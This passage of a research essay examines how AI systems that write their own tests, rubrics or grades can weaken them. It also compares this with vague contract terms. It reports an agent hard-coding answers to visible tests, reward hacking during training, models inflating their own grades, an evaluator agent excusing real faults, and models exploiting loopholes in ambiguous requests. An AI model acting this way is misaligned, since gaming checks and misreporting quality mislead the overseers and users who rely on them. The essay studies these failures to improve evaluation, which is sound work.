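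A human-written measure can also miss what people want. Nine of the 67 humanoid agents earned at least 75% of the supplied reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a similar reward by hopping backwards. In an assistive task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

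Cardenoso and Caarls have the model write the measure of success as well as the reward. Their system matched or beat Eureka in their experiments, although the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find good ones. An error in the model's interpretation of the task could end up in both the reward and the measure, which would then agree despite the error.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

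Coding agents face this problem whenever they test their own work. Suppose a company asks for a function that counts the days of leave an employee takes between two dates. The agent assumes that the second date is the day the employee returns to work, and writes:

```python
def leave_days(start, end):
    return (end - start).days

def test_leave_days():
    assert leave_days(date(2026, 3, 2), date(2026, 3, 6)) == 4
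```

The test passes and runs every line of the function. But the company meant the second date to be the last day off. An employee away from Monday 2 March to Friday 6 March takes five days, but the function counts four. It also counts a single day off as zero. More tests based on the agent's reading would also pass, but one example from the payroll office would expose the mistake.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much worse a model's tests are when it writes them after faulty code. They collected faulty programs from five smaller models and kept those whose faults were hard to find. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the original request. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the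 request alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap. Even tests written from deliberately vague requests were better than tests written after seeing the code.

Both percentages are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults, so the difference between them matters more than their size. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, did not reveal the difference, since it averaged above 95% in both cases. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage was only weakly related to catching bugs when models wrote the tests from faulty code.

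Better models may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the models that wrote the most good tests for correct code also wrote the most misguided tests for faulty code. A model that is good at working out what code does will also faithfully describe the code's mistakes. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the code, but the model can still misread the request the same way both times.

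### How many faults agent-written tests catch

Mutation testing measures the strength of tests by planting faults in copies of a working program. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 applications and asked them to write a complete set of tests for each. Each mutant broke one requirement. Separately, the same models built the applications from the same specifications. The table gives average percentages.

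| Model | Mutants its tests caught | Reference tests its own code passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 65.4 |

The agents were much better at building software than at testing it. Most of their tests were correct but checked too little. One specification said that a command accepts several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the fault. Claude Opus 5 requested a script for a particular command-line program, but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the right commands, so a script for a different program passed. The combined tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini still missed 41% of the mutants.

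Agents also produced much of the benchmark, including the specifications and the mutants, which the researchers then checked. The reference tests catch every mutant, so a perfect score is possible. But most mutants fail only one reference test, which probably makes them harder to catch than ordinary bugs. The specifications, however, were unusually thorough. When the researchers replaced them with developers' own documentation for 30 applications, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

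Agents compare well with people at writing unit tests, which check small pieces of code and are easier to write than tests covering a whole application from its description. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports mutation scores of 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's, 55% for Codex's and 57% for human-written ones. The human-written tests caught more mutants each, however, at 3.43 against 0.24 for Claude's. A high mutation score also doesn't show that the tests add much to existing ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that only about 5% of mutants were caught by agents' tests and missed by all the other tests in the comparison.

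### Passing the visible tests

Even good tests become less informative when an agent can see them and keeps working until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, study this with 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The benchmark supplies two sets of tests for each task, and the agent writes neither. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and they mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features in ways that the specification already requires. The measure is the difference in pass rates:

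gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores also tended to be wider for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size.

The most extreme case came from a task to build a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

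Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share information about the tables. Combining features is also harder than building them one at a time, so a gap could appear even without an exploit. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that an agent tried to exploit them.

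Showing the agent more combined tests cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Human supervision did not remove the problem either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler under continuous supervision, using an established collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed all of them but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The established collection contained only valid programs, so it did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

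### What poor tests do to training

Developers also use tests as rewards when they train coding models, and a bad test can reinforce the wrong behavior thousands of times. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turns past software fixes on GitHub into training tasks, each with tests that must fail before the original fix and pass after it. This requirement shows that the tests detect the fix, but they may not match the written request. Some requests relied on private discussions that the model could not see, and some tests required output that included the original developer's typos.

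The team built an agent to filter out tasks with unclear requests or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a zero success rate doesn't necessarily mean a task is hard.

Good tests still left room for shortcuts. In 4.3% of training attempts the model retrieved existing solution material, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team responded with a monitor that examined each attempt and penalized suspicious behaviour, and updated it as new shortcuts appeared. The average results on the three benchmarks were:

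| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed after suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points even though honest solutions became much more common. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The result still calls for some caution because the same monitor shaped the training and determined which solutions counted as clean, so the model may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor misses.

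Hidden tests would not have caught every shortcut, because a copied fix can be correct. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests barely improved detection of reward hacking in programming problems, while a model that judged the solutions worked well in clear cases.

### Who should own the tests

A person should decide the tests that settle what the request means. These tests cover cases where two reasonable readings give different answers, such as a single day of leave, or where a mistake would be serious. The person doesn't have to write code, because an agent can turn an input and its expected result into a test. Agents can write most of the remaining tests, preferably from the request and before they see any code.

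In Tencent's *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), one agent turns a design document into tests before another writes the game. This order keeps the tests from copying mistakes in the code, but both agents rely on the same document, so an error in it can affect both the tests and the game. Tencent's separate evaluation of the finished games therefore used only the original request and what appeared on the screen.

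Visible tests are useful for individual features, because the agent needs feedback to fix its mistakes. Tests with new inputs and combinations of features are better kept hidden, as long as they don't add requirements. Hidden tests stay useful only if the agent doesn't get repeated feedback on them, because it could use that feedback to optimize for them too.

Before relying on a draft, developers can check it with mutation testing. Here are three changes to the leave function and what the agent's test makes of them:

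| Change | Result for 2–6 March | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two dates | −4 | Yes |
| Always return 4 | 4 | No |
| Add one day | 5 | Yes |

The test catches two of the three changes, for a mutation score of 67%. The change it misses shows that it needs an example with a different answer. But the last change corrects the function, and the test's score rises because it rejects that change. When nobody has checked the code, a mutation score measures only how well the tests detect changes in the code's current behavior.

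Egashira and colleagues avoid this by starting from a working application and deriving each fault from a written requirement. They also discard any test that fails on the working version, since a test that always fails would catch every mutant. A new program has no working version to start from, so someone has to check the expected answers first. For the leave function, one example from the payroll office would be enough to reveal the error, because a single day off counts as one day and the agent's code returns zero.

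## When the system being judged writes its own criteria

The agent that wrote the leave function had nothing to gain from its faulty test. But when a model is rewarded for meeting criteria it wrote for its own work, it can raise its score by either improving the work or weakening the criteria, and weakening the criteria is usually easier.

### Why easy criteria pay

Suppose a user asks for advice on writing an essay about college life and wants the answer in capital letters and no more than 30 words. A demanding rubric would check the capitals, the word count and whether the advice is specific enough to use. An easy one would check that the answer is in English, mentions college and stays on topic. A long answer in lower case would fail much of the demanding rubric but get full marks on the easy one.

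Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write easy rubrics even if the model doesn't intend to, because it makes high-scoring text more likely. If that text includes the rubric, an attempt that happens to have easy criteria tends to score higher than the model's other attempts, so the model comes to write such criteria more often.

### The Think-with-Rubrics experiment

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a model under nearly these conditions. The model, Qwen3-8B-Base, writes a rubric and then an answer. A separate verifier, whose own training has finished, checks the answer against the model's rubric and against a "gold" rubric that the model never sees. Despite the name, the gold rubrics come from OpenRubrics, a collection that models also helped to write. The reward is

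R = 0.3 × gold + 0.5 × self + 0.2 × format

Here "gold" and "self" are the weighted shares of criteria met under each rubric. The format term requires output that software can read, and depends on the number of criteria, n:

format = max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5)

Yu and colleagues added a term based on the number of criteria, which peaks at ten and falls to zero at five and fifteen. They expected the model might otherwise write a few trivial criteria to collect the reward.

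The table compares versions of the training. The first column of results averages three benchmarks of instruction following, and the next two come from benchmarks of open-ended tasks. The last column shows how well another model picked the best answer on RewardBench 2, a test for judges, when it used the trained model's rubrics.

| Training | Instruction following | WildBench (1–10) | EvalAgent (%) | Rubrics used for judging (%) |
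|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, gold score | 54.01 | 3.57 | 39.95 | – |
| Own rubric first, gold score only | 56.81 | 4.69 | 47.77 | 74.55 |
| Own rubric first, self score only | 57.17 | 4.33 | 43.02 | 68.13 |
| Own rubric first, both scores | 57.88 | 4.76 | 50.12 | 73.63 |

The full method beat ordinary reasoning by 3.87 points. About 2.8 of those points remained when only the gold score counted, so most of the gain seems to come from writing the criteria down before answering. In the college essay example, a model using ordinary reasoning listed the requirements for capitals and word limit, declared both satisfied, and then gave an answer that violated both. The model that wrote a rubric first answered with sixteen words in capitals.

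Training on self-written rubrics alone worked about as well as training on gold rubrics alone. The scores differed by 0.36 points, which is too small a gap to show which is better, since Yu and colleagues report no error bars. On a smaller 4B model, self-written rubrics led to scores 3.7 points higher across two benchmarks. But they did worse on WildBench and EvalAgent, where a good answer depends more on requirements the user never states. Models were also poor at inferring such requirements in RubricBench.

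### A limit on number does not limit ease

An invented example shows what the reward formula allows. One attempt meets all ten of its trivial criteria, but its answer scores only 0.5 on the gold rubric. Another meets seven of its ten demanding criteria, and its answer scores 0.7.

| Attempt | Gold | Self | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trivial criteria | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.85 |
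| Ten demanding criteria | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.76 |

The worse answer earns more, and would continue to do so until its gold score fell below 0.2. The format term makes no difference because it depends only on the number of criteria, not on what they require.

Giving the gold rubric more weight reduces the incentive to write easy criteria. If the gold score had a weight of 0.5 and the self score 0.3, the trivial attempt would score 0.75 and the demanding one 0.76. Yu and colleagues tried this ratio of weights, and the benchmark average was 57.10, less than a point below their best result. Developers could therefore reduce the incentive considerably with little loss in benchmark performance, though a narrow lead in one example does not guarantee that easy criteria never lead to a higher score.

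### Why the rubrics did not become trivial

The model does not seem to have fully exploited this loophole. After training on the self score alone, its answers met 69% of its own criteria on one benchmark and 75% on another. Trivial criteria would have pushed both figures close to 100%. Training on the gold score alone produced almost the same percentages, even though it did not directly reward easier criteria.

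The model could also have raised its reward more simply, by adding trivial criteria. With both scores in the reward, it averaged 6.7 criteria on IFEval, one of the instruction benchmarks, and raising that average to ten would have added about 0.13. This suggests that training had not gone far enough for the model to exploit the reward fully.

The rubrics still led to fewer correct choices on RewardBench 2, down from 71.7% before reinforcement learning to 68.1% after training on the self score alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that the rubrics had become cues for the model's own writing instead of general standards. Looser criteria could also explain the drop, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers removed the limit on the number of criteria, the rubrics shrank to about four, but they did not necessarily become easier to meet. In a published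 example, the answer scored only 27% on two broad criteria, compared with 81% on thirteen narrow ones.

We can only guess why there was no collapse. One possible reason is that training lasted only 120 steps, with the best results after about 90. The model had also learned from up to 5,000 examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have produced trivial rubrics too rarely for the algorithm to reinforce them. The gold score may have helped by penalizing poor answers, but that cannot explain the run that used only the self score. In every run, the model could change its criteria but not the verifier.

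The short training is a plausible explanation, given the results of longer experiments with other self-generated rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models earned rewards for agreeing with their own most common answer. One small model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse in accuracy on unseen problems as the self-assigned reward jumped. These models did not write criteria, so the comparison is only suggestive.

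### Rewarding criteria for being informative

Developers can also reward the model for writing useful criteria. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, had one model solve mathematics problems and write criteria for its own reasoning. A criterion counted only if some attempts met it and others didn't, and if meeting it correlated with getting the right answer at more than 0.2. The model earned a reward based on the share of its criteria that passed this test.

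Over training, the criteria became harder to satisfy and better at predicting correct answers. Without the extra reward, the model satisfied its criteria more and more often, but the criteria predicted correct answers only about as well as before. This shows that criteria can become too easy just because the model gets better at the task and the criteria don't get hard enough to match. It differs somewhat from the incentive problem, because that version rewarded the criteria writer only for correct formatting.

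The 8B model trained with the full method solved 37.5% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 34.8% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, so self-written criteria can remain useful over a long training run when known answers constrain them.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, went further in separating the two rewards. Their agent splits a task into parts and delegates them to copies of itself, writing a rubric for each part before the copy begins. The copy earns a reward for meeting the rubric, but that reward does not reinforce the rubric's text. The rubric writer earns more when its criteria rank attempts that pass an outside check above attempts that fail it. Lyu and colleagues decided against using the overall task's reward for this because the writer and the solver could then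 learn to inflate scores together.

In a crafting game, agents succeeded 72.3% of the time without training in rubric writing and 74.8% with it. Success fell to 65.8% when the rubric writer also earned a reward for spreading scores widely. A rubric that ranks every attempt backwards spreads scores just as widely as one that ranks them correctly, so the extra reward did not favour accurate criteria. The method needs verifiable outcomes, which limits its use for open-ended work.

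### When the model sets its own grade

The incentive is even stronger when a model controls the verdict. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that determines a reward instead of doing the task. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles in one sentence, training for 500 rounds under three conditions:

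- Control: an outside measure set the reward.
- Honest: the model also graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was the reward.

If honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, and the model can always give itself a 1, then claiming the top grade earns at least 1 − r more, whatever the quality of the work. Africa and Ting prove that claiming the top grade remains the better choice however much the model values future rewards.

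Inflation here is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The Selfgrade reward for Llama's summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Control. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit the reward at the same time.

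Some inflation occurred even in the Honest condition, where it earned no reward. Part of the 0.55 may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The gap of about 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence of the reward's effect, since self-grades were requested in the same way in both.

These models graded themselves but did not write the grading criteria. A model can give itself a perfect grade by writing a single number, but to exploit a rubric it must write criteria that a separate verifier will accept as met. Writing easier criteria should therefore be harder to learn than inflating grades, which may be another reason it did not become dominant in Think-with-Rubrics. In a forum post summarizing the experiment, the researchers say that wireheading isn't a huge concern now, because developers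 usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models train continuously without supervision.

### Shared style without a strategy

A model's criteria can favour its own work even without a reward. One reason is that it makes the same mistakes in the criteria as in the work, as with the leave function and its test. *Silencer* had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then compared their results with those on human-written tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, it divided each model's score by the average for all seven. On average, this ratio was higher on a model's own test than on the human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with a mean score of 60%, the mathematics figure amounts to about six percentage points.

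Wrong answers in the model's answer key accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Topics the model was good at and familiar wording explained the rest. A rubric can contain the same kind of error, such as requiring a wrong drug dose that the model also recommends. *Silencer* reduced the bias by having several models correct and reword one another's tests, which also raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

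The translation study by Xu and colleagues also points to shared habits. In languages with little training data, each model tended to repeat itself in its own way, and translated its own kind of text better than its rivals did. When translating from Bemba into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 each had a self-bias of about −0.6, where a negative score means the model favours itself. From English into Bemba, the figures were −0.15 for Gemini and +0.14 for Claude. Models that deliberately favoured themselves would have had just as much reason to do so when translating from English, though perhaps less opportunity. Habits do not explain everything, because GPT-4.1's self-bias on chatbot prompts was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

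When Gemini wrote a Bemba text together with its English translation, instead of the text alone, an independent measure of translation errors fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that models avoid writing texts they cannot translate well, which closely resembles setting easy criteria. No reward encouraged this, so a system may set itself easy tasks just by writing what it knows how to handle.

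In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to review rubrics for security reports, with no reward involved. When given a human-written rubric, Claude Opus 5.5 added requirements that the task did not include, such as advice on fixing the problems. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. When given a rubric with a check for unexpected omissions that had been learned from labelled reports, the same model deleted that check. The first rubric became stricter and the second more lenient, but both moved towards the model's idea of a good report.

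In a related test, the model wrote sample reports, and a judge applying the model's rubric agreed with the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72. The same rubric failed 94% of the researchers' correct reports because they lacked the extra advice that the model had included in its own passing reports. A rubric can therefore favor its author's work over other people's even if the author didn't plan it that way.

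A model's omissions also need to be compared with the normal variation in criteria between attempts. In *DRACO* (2026), the model in training wrote an average of 3.8 criteria per attempt, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.4, and missed most of GPT-5.4's criteria. But GPT-5.4's own criteria for one attempt covered only 43% of those it wrote for another attempt at the same task. The model in training covered an even smaller share, but this may reflect weaker drafting, since nothing shows that it left out criteria to help itself. Self-preference when judging can add to any of these effects, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) documents.

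### Sprint contracts

Some coding systems let the agent doing the work draft its own criteria but require another agent to agree to them. One example is Anthropic's system of planner, generator and evaluator agents, which an engineer there described in March 2026. The planner turns a short request into a specification, and the generator builds the application in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator starts writing code only after they agree.

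In one project to build an application for making video games, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator used the finished software as a person would and reported specific faults. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to input.

The main problem was that early versions of the evaluator found real faults, explained them away as minor, and approved the work. Having a second agent agree to the contract therefore helps little if that agent later excuses failures. Over several rounds, the engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. The engineer found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

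The generator has less reason to write easy criteria in a sprint contract than it would in training, because passing does not change the model, but an easy contract could still save it work. The engineer did not compare the generator's contracts with ones drafted by an agent that would not do the building, so this case cannot show whether the generator's proposals were lenient.

Anthropic later removed the sprints because Claude Opus 4.6 could manage long builds without them, and the evaluator checked the work at the end instead. On a music application, the evaluator's feedback referred to features that the planner's specification required but the generator had not built, such as moving clips along a timeline. This gave the planner, which did not build the application, a larger part in setting the standard. The evaluator remained useful for work that the generator could not yet do reliably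 alone.

### A test for deliberate self-serving drafting

The evidence shows that models inflate their own grades when they benefit from it and that shared habits can bias a test, but nobody appears to have shown that a model deliberately writes criteria to favour itself. A proper test of this would vary what the drafting model stands to gain and keep everything else the same.

Researchers could start with a fixed set of answers from several models, including the drafter, and have experts rate their quality. The drafter would then write rubrics for the same tasks in separate conversations. Half of the prompts would say that the drafter will do the task and needs a high score, and half that an unrelated model will do it. Judges from other model families would apply the rubrics without knowing who wrote each answer or which prompt the drafter saw. The results might look like these invented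 scores:

| Who the prompt says will do the task | Drafter's answers | Equally good answers by others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| The drafter | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The difference of 0.04 in the first row comes from shared style, which would appear even if the drafter had nothing at stake. In the second row, other models' scores rise by 0.05, which suggests the criteria are easier, although researchers should also check whether more poor answers pass. The difference between the two groups also grows by 0.07, which means the criteria now favour the drafter in particular.

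A change like this could still have an innocent cause, such as the drafter thinking about the task differently when it expects to do it. Researchers could add a prompt telling the drafter that it benefits if the performer fails. A strategic drafter should then write harsher criteria, especially for requirements the performer tends to miss. Researchers could also choose tasks with a requirement that the drafter usually fails and other models usually meet. If the drafter includes that requirement when others will do the task but omits it when its own score is at stake, that is much stronger evidence of strategy than a generally lenient rubric. The case would be stronger still if the drafter's reasoning explicitly mentioned the advantage, but the lack of such a mention would not rule out strategy.

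Each condition would need many drafts per task, because even GPT-5.4's drafts varied so much from one another. A separate experiment could test the effect of training by rewarding two copies of a model for meeting their own rubrics, with the reward reinforcing the rubric's text in only one copy. If that copy's rubrics passed more of a fixed set of poor answers as training went on, and the other copy's did not, the reward would have made the criteria easier. Showing that the model did this deliberately would still require evidence that it changes its criteria when the prompt changes what it stands to gain.

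## Vague terms and who interprets them later

A drafter can gain an advantage by writing easy criteria, or by leaving an important word vague and arguing about its meaning once the results are in. If a contract pays a bonus for a "substantial improvement", the parties can agree on how much improvement is substantial before the work starts, when nobody knows the result. Otherwise a judge has to decide afterward, when everyone knows how much each interpretation would pay and the parties have a financial reason to influence the decision.

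Contract language can leave a question open in three ways.

| Problem | Contract phrase | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "The supplier will use best efforts to deliver on time" | No clear line separates best efforts from merely good ones |
| Ambiguity | "The fee is due if the client approves the design and the tests pass or the deadline expires" | If the client rejects the design and the deadline expires, one grouping of the words makes the fee due and the other does not |
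| Gap | "The seller will deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" | A hurricane may destroy the crop |

A gap is an omission, while vague and ambiguous wording both leave a criterion underspecified. Ambiguity is often easy to fix. For example, a comma would settle the meaning of the fee clause. Adding a sentence about the hurricane would fill that gap, but it would not cover the next event that nobody foresaw. Vagueness is harder to remove because any exact definition of "best efforts" will misjudge some cases.

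### Deciding now or later

Legal scholars call a requirement a rule if its details are fixed in advance, and a standard if a judge supplies them later. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines the two by this difference in timing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it.

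The choice between defining a term and leaving it vague depends partly on how likely a dispute is. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 to define a term, and leaving it vague creates a 5% chance of a dispute that costs $40,000. The expected cost of the dispute is $2,000, so leaving the term vague is cheaper. If a model writes the definition and a lawyer charges $500 to check it, defining the term is cheaper. AI drafting should make precise terms more attractive, but only if someone knows what the principal wants the definition to say.

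Even unlimited drafting would leave some questions open. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts stay incomplete, and most have a counterpart in reward design. People can't foresee everything, and there are some facts a court can't verify. Parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or to let a third party with better information fill the gap. A party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something valuable. For instance, a seller who knows a storm is likely may prefer not to mention storms.

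Law and custom add implied terms to human contracts, so a court may excuse the pea seller after a hurricane even if the contract doesn't mention hurricanes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way.

### Why parties choose vague terms

Companies with expensive lawyers still use vague terms in very large deals. A takeover usually takes months to close, and most agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change". In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), Choi and Triantis ask why the parties rarely replace this phrase with a number, such as a minimum level of earnings, which would be easy to write and check.

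One reason to use a vague term is that easily measured numbers are noisy. A company's share price can fall in a general panic while its business stays healthy, and a test based on that price would let a buyer out of the deal. The price can also hold up while the business declines, and the same test would then hold the buyer to the deal. A court that looks at all the evidence can do better, although it is slow, costly and sometimes wrong.

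Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of going to court can itself be useful, because it discourages weak claims. In a simplified version of their argument, a buyer withdraws and the seller, who knows whether the change was really material, has to decide whether to sue. Let S be the amount at stake, C the seller's cost of suing and q the chance that the court decides correctly. A seller with a good case sues if qS > C, and a seller with a bad case sues if (1 − q)S > C. The cost keeps out only the bad cases when

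(1 − q)S < C < qS

With $10 million at stake and a court that is right 80% of the time, only sellers with good cases sue when litigation costs between $2 million and $8 million. Below that range every seller sues, and above it none do. The parties can adjust the stakes by agreeing on a fixed termination fee. If a model judged disputes for a few cents, sellers with bad cases would have little reason not to sue.

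Vague terms can also change a price without a court ruling. When Choi and Triantis wrote, no buyer had persuaded the Delaware courts, which hear many takeover disputes, that a material adverse change had occurred. But in 2007 a buyer made that claim against Accredited Home Lenders, and the parties settled on $11.75 a share instead of $15.10. The lender had just disclosed serious financial trouble and was in a weak position anyway, but the material adverse change clause gave the buyer a way to renegotiate.

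Vague terms don't always serve both parties. Vague wording makes a deal easier to reach because each side can read into it what it wants, and bankers whose pay depends on a signed agreement don't bear the cost of a later dispute. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, openly advises drafters to prefer a vague term that gives them a material strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, Thomas still recommends vague wording if a precise term would let the other side get around the rules, with precise examples added when other considerations favour precision.

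### A bonus for "substantial" improvement

An AI agent working for a software vendor drafts this clause:

> The client will pay a bonus of $100,000 if the new system brings a substantial improvement in average order-processing time.

The new system cuts the average by 12%. The expected payment is $100,000 × p, where p is the chance that whoever interprets the clause considers 12% substantial. The values of p below are invented.

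| Who interprets "substantial" | Chance of a yes | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | 95% | $95,000 |
| A neutral arbitrator | 50% | $50,000 |
| The client | 10% | $10,000 |

The vendor would gain $45,000 if it took the arbitrator's place. A drafter can exploit this by putting the vague word and the choice of interpreter in separate clauses, which the client may not connect. Reviewers should therefore read those clauses together.

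The clause affects what the parties pay even if they never go to arbitration. If arbitration would cost each side $20,000, the vendor expects to end up with $30,000 and the client expects to spend $70,000. Both would do better with any settlement between those amounts. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, point out that parties can also agree on who has to prove what. With evidence as evenly balanced as this, the side that has to prove its case will probably lose.

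A threshold removes the argument over the word:

> The client will pay a bonus of $100,000 if average order-processing time is at least 10% lower in the 90 days after launch than in the 90 days before.

A result of 12% now earns the full bonus no matter who reads the clause. But a result of 9.9% earns nothing, and the vendor has no reason to go beyond 10%. The vendor can also reach 10% without making anything faster. If 90 of every 100 orders are simple and take 40 minutes, and the other ten are complex and take 140, the average is 50 minutes. If the vendor sends six of the complex orders to a manual queue that the system doesn't measure, the average of the remaining 94 falls to 44.3 minutes. The client then owes $100,000 because the measured improvement is 11.5%.

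Numbers can also distort behaviour when nobody is trying to cheat. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes AI trading agents with an adjustable activity level. When the developers set a numerical floor for each level, the agents treated the floors as targets, and agents at level 5 traded less than those at levels 3 and 4. The intended order returned once the developers replaced the floors with comparative wording. Some agents also read permission to allocate "up to 33%" to an asset as an instruction to hold equal shares. This is the developers' account of one system that they were also changing in other ways, but it suggests that a model may treat a numerical limit as a target.

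Two changes could improve the bonus clause. The first is a payment of $5,000 per percentage point, up to 20 points, which would make the step from 9.9% to 10% worth $500 instead of $100,000, and a result of 12% worth $60,000. The second is a requirement that the gain not come from "excluding, rejecting or delaying orders, or otherwise changing which orders count". That wording combines precise examples with a vague catch-all that someone will have to interpret. Takeover agreements use the same mixture. In its 2009 merger agreement with Pfizer, the drug company Wyeth promised "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its business, and also accepted exact limits, such as $50 million for any single acquisition.

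### Do models recognise loopholes?

An unclear term is more dangerous if the performer can see the intended meaning and choose another. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested 14 models for this. In each scenario, the model had a goal of its own and an instruction to comply with another party's request or rule. The request or rule had an obvious meaning that worked against the model's goal and a less obvious one that served it.

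In the simplest scenario, the model owns a set of objects, has to keep as many as possible, and is asked for "some" of them. Giving one satisfies the request literally, but the person almost certainly wants more. Llama 3.1 70B gave exactly one in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models usually gave more than one. Models that exploited it did so whether they had ten objects or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive.

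These models understood the request. When the researchers asked whether the person wanted one object or more than one, Llama 70B and Gemini answered correctly every time. In its written reasoning about a request for pencils, Llama called "some" ambiguous, noted that it usually implies a small unspecified quantity, and then chose one because that minimized the loss.

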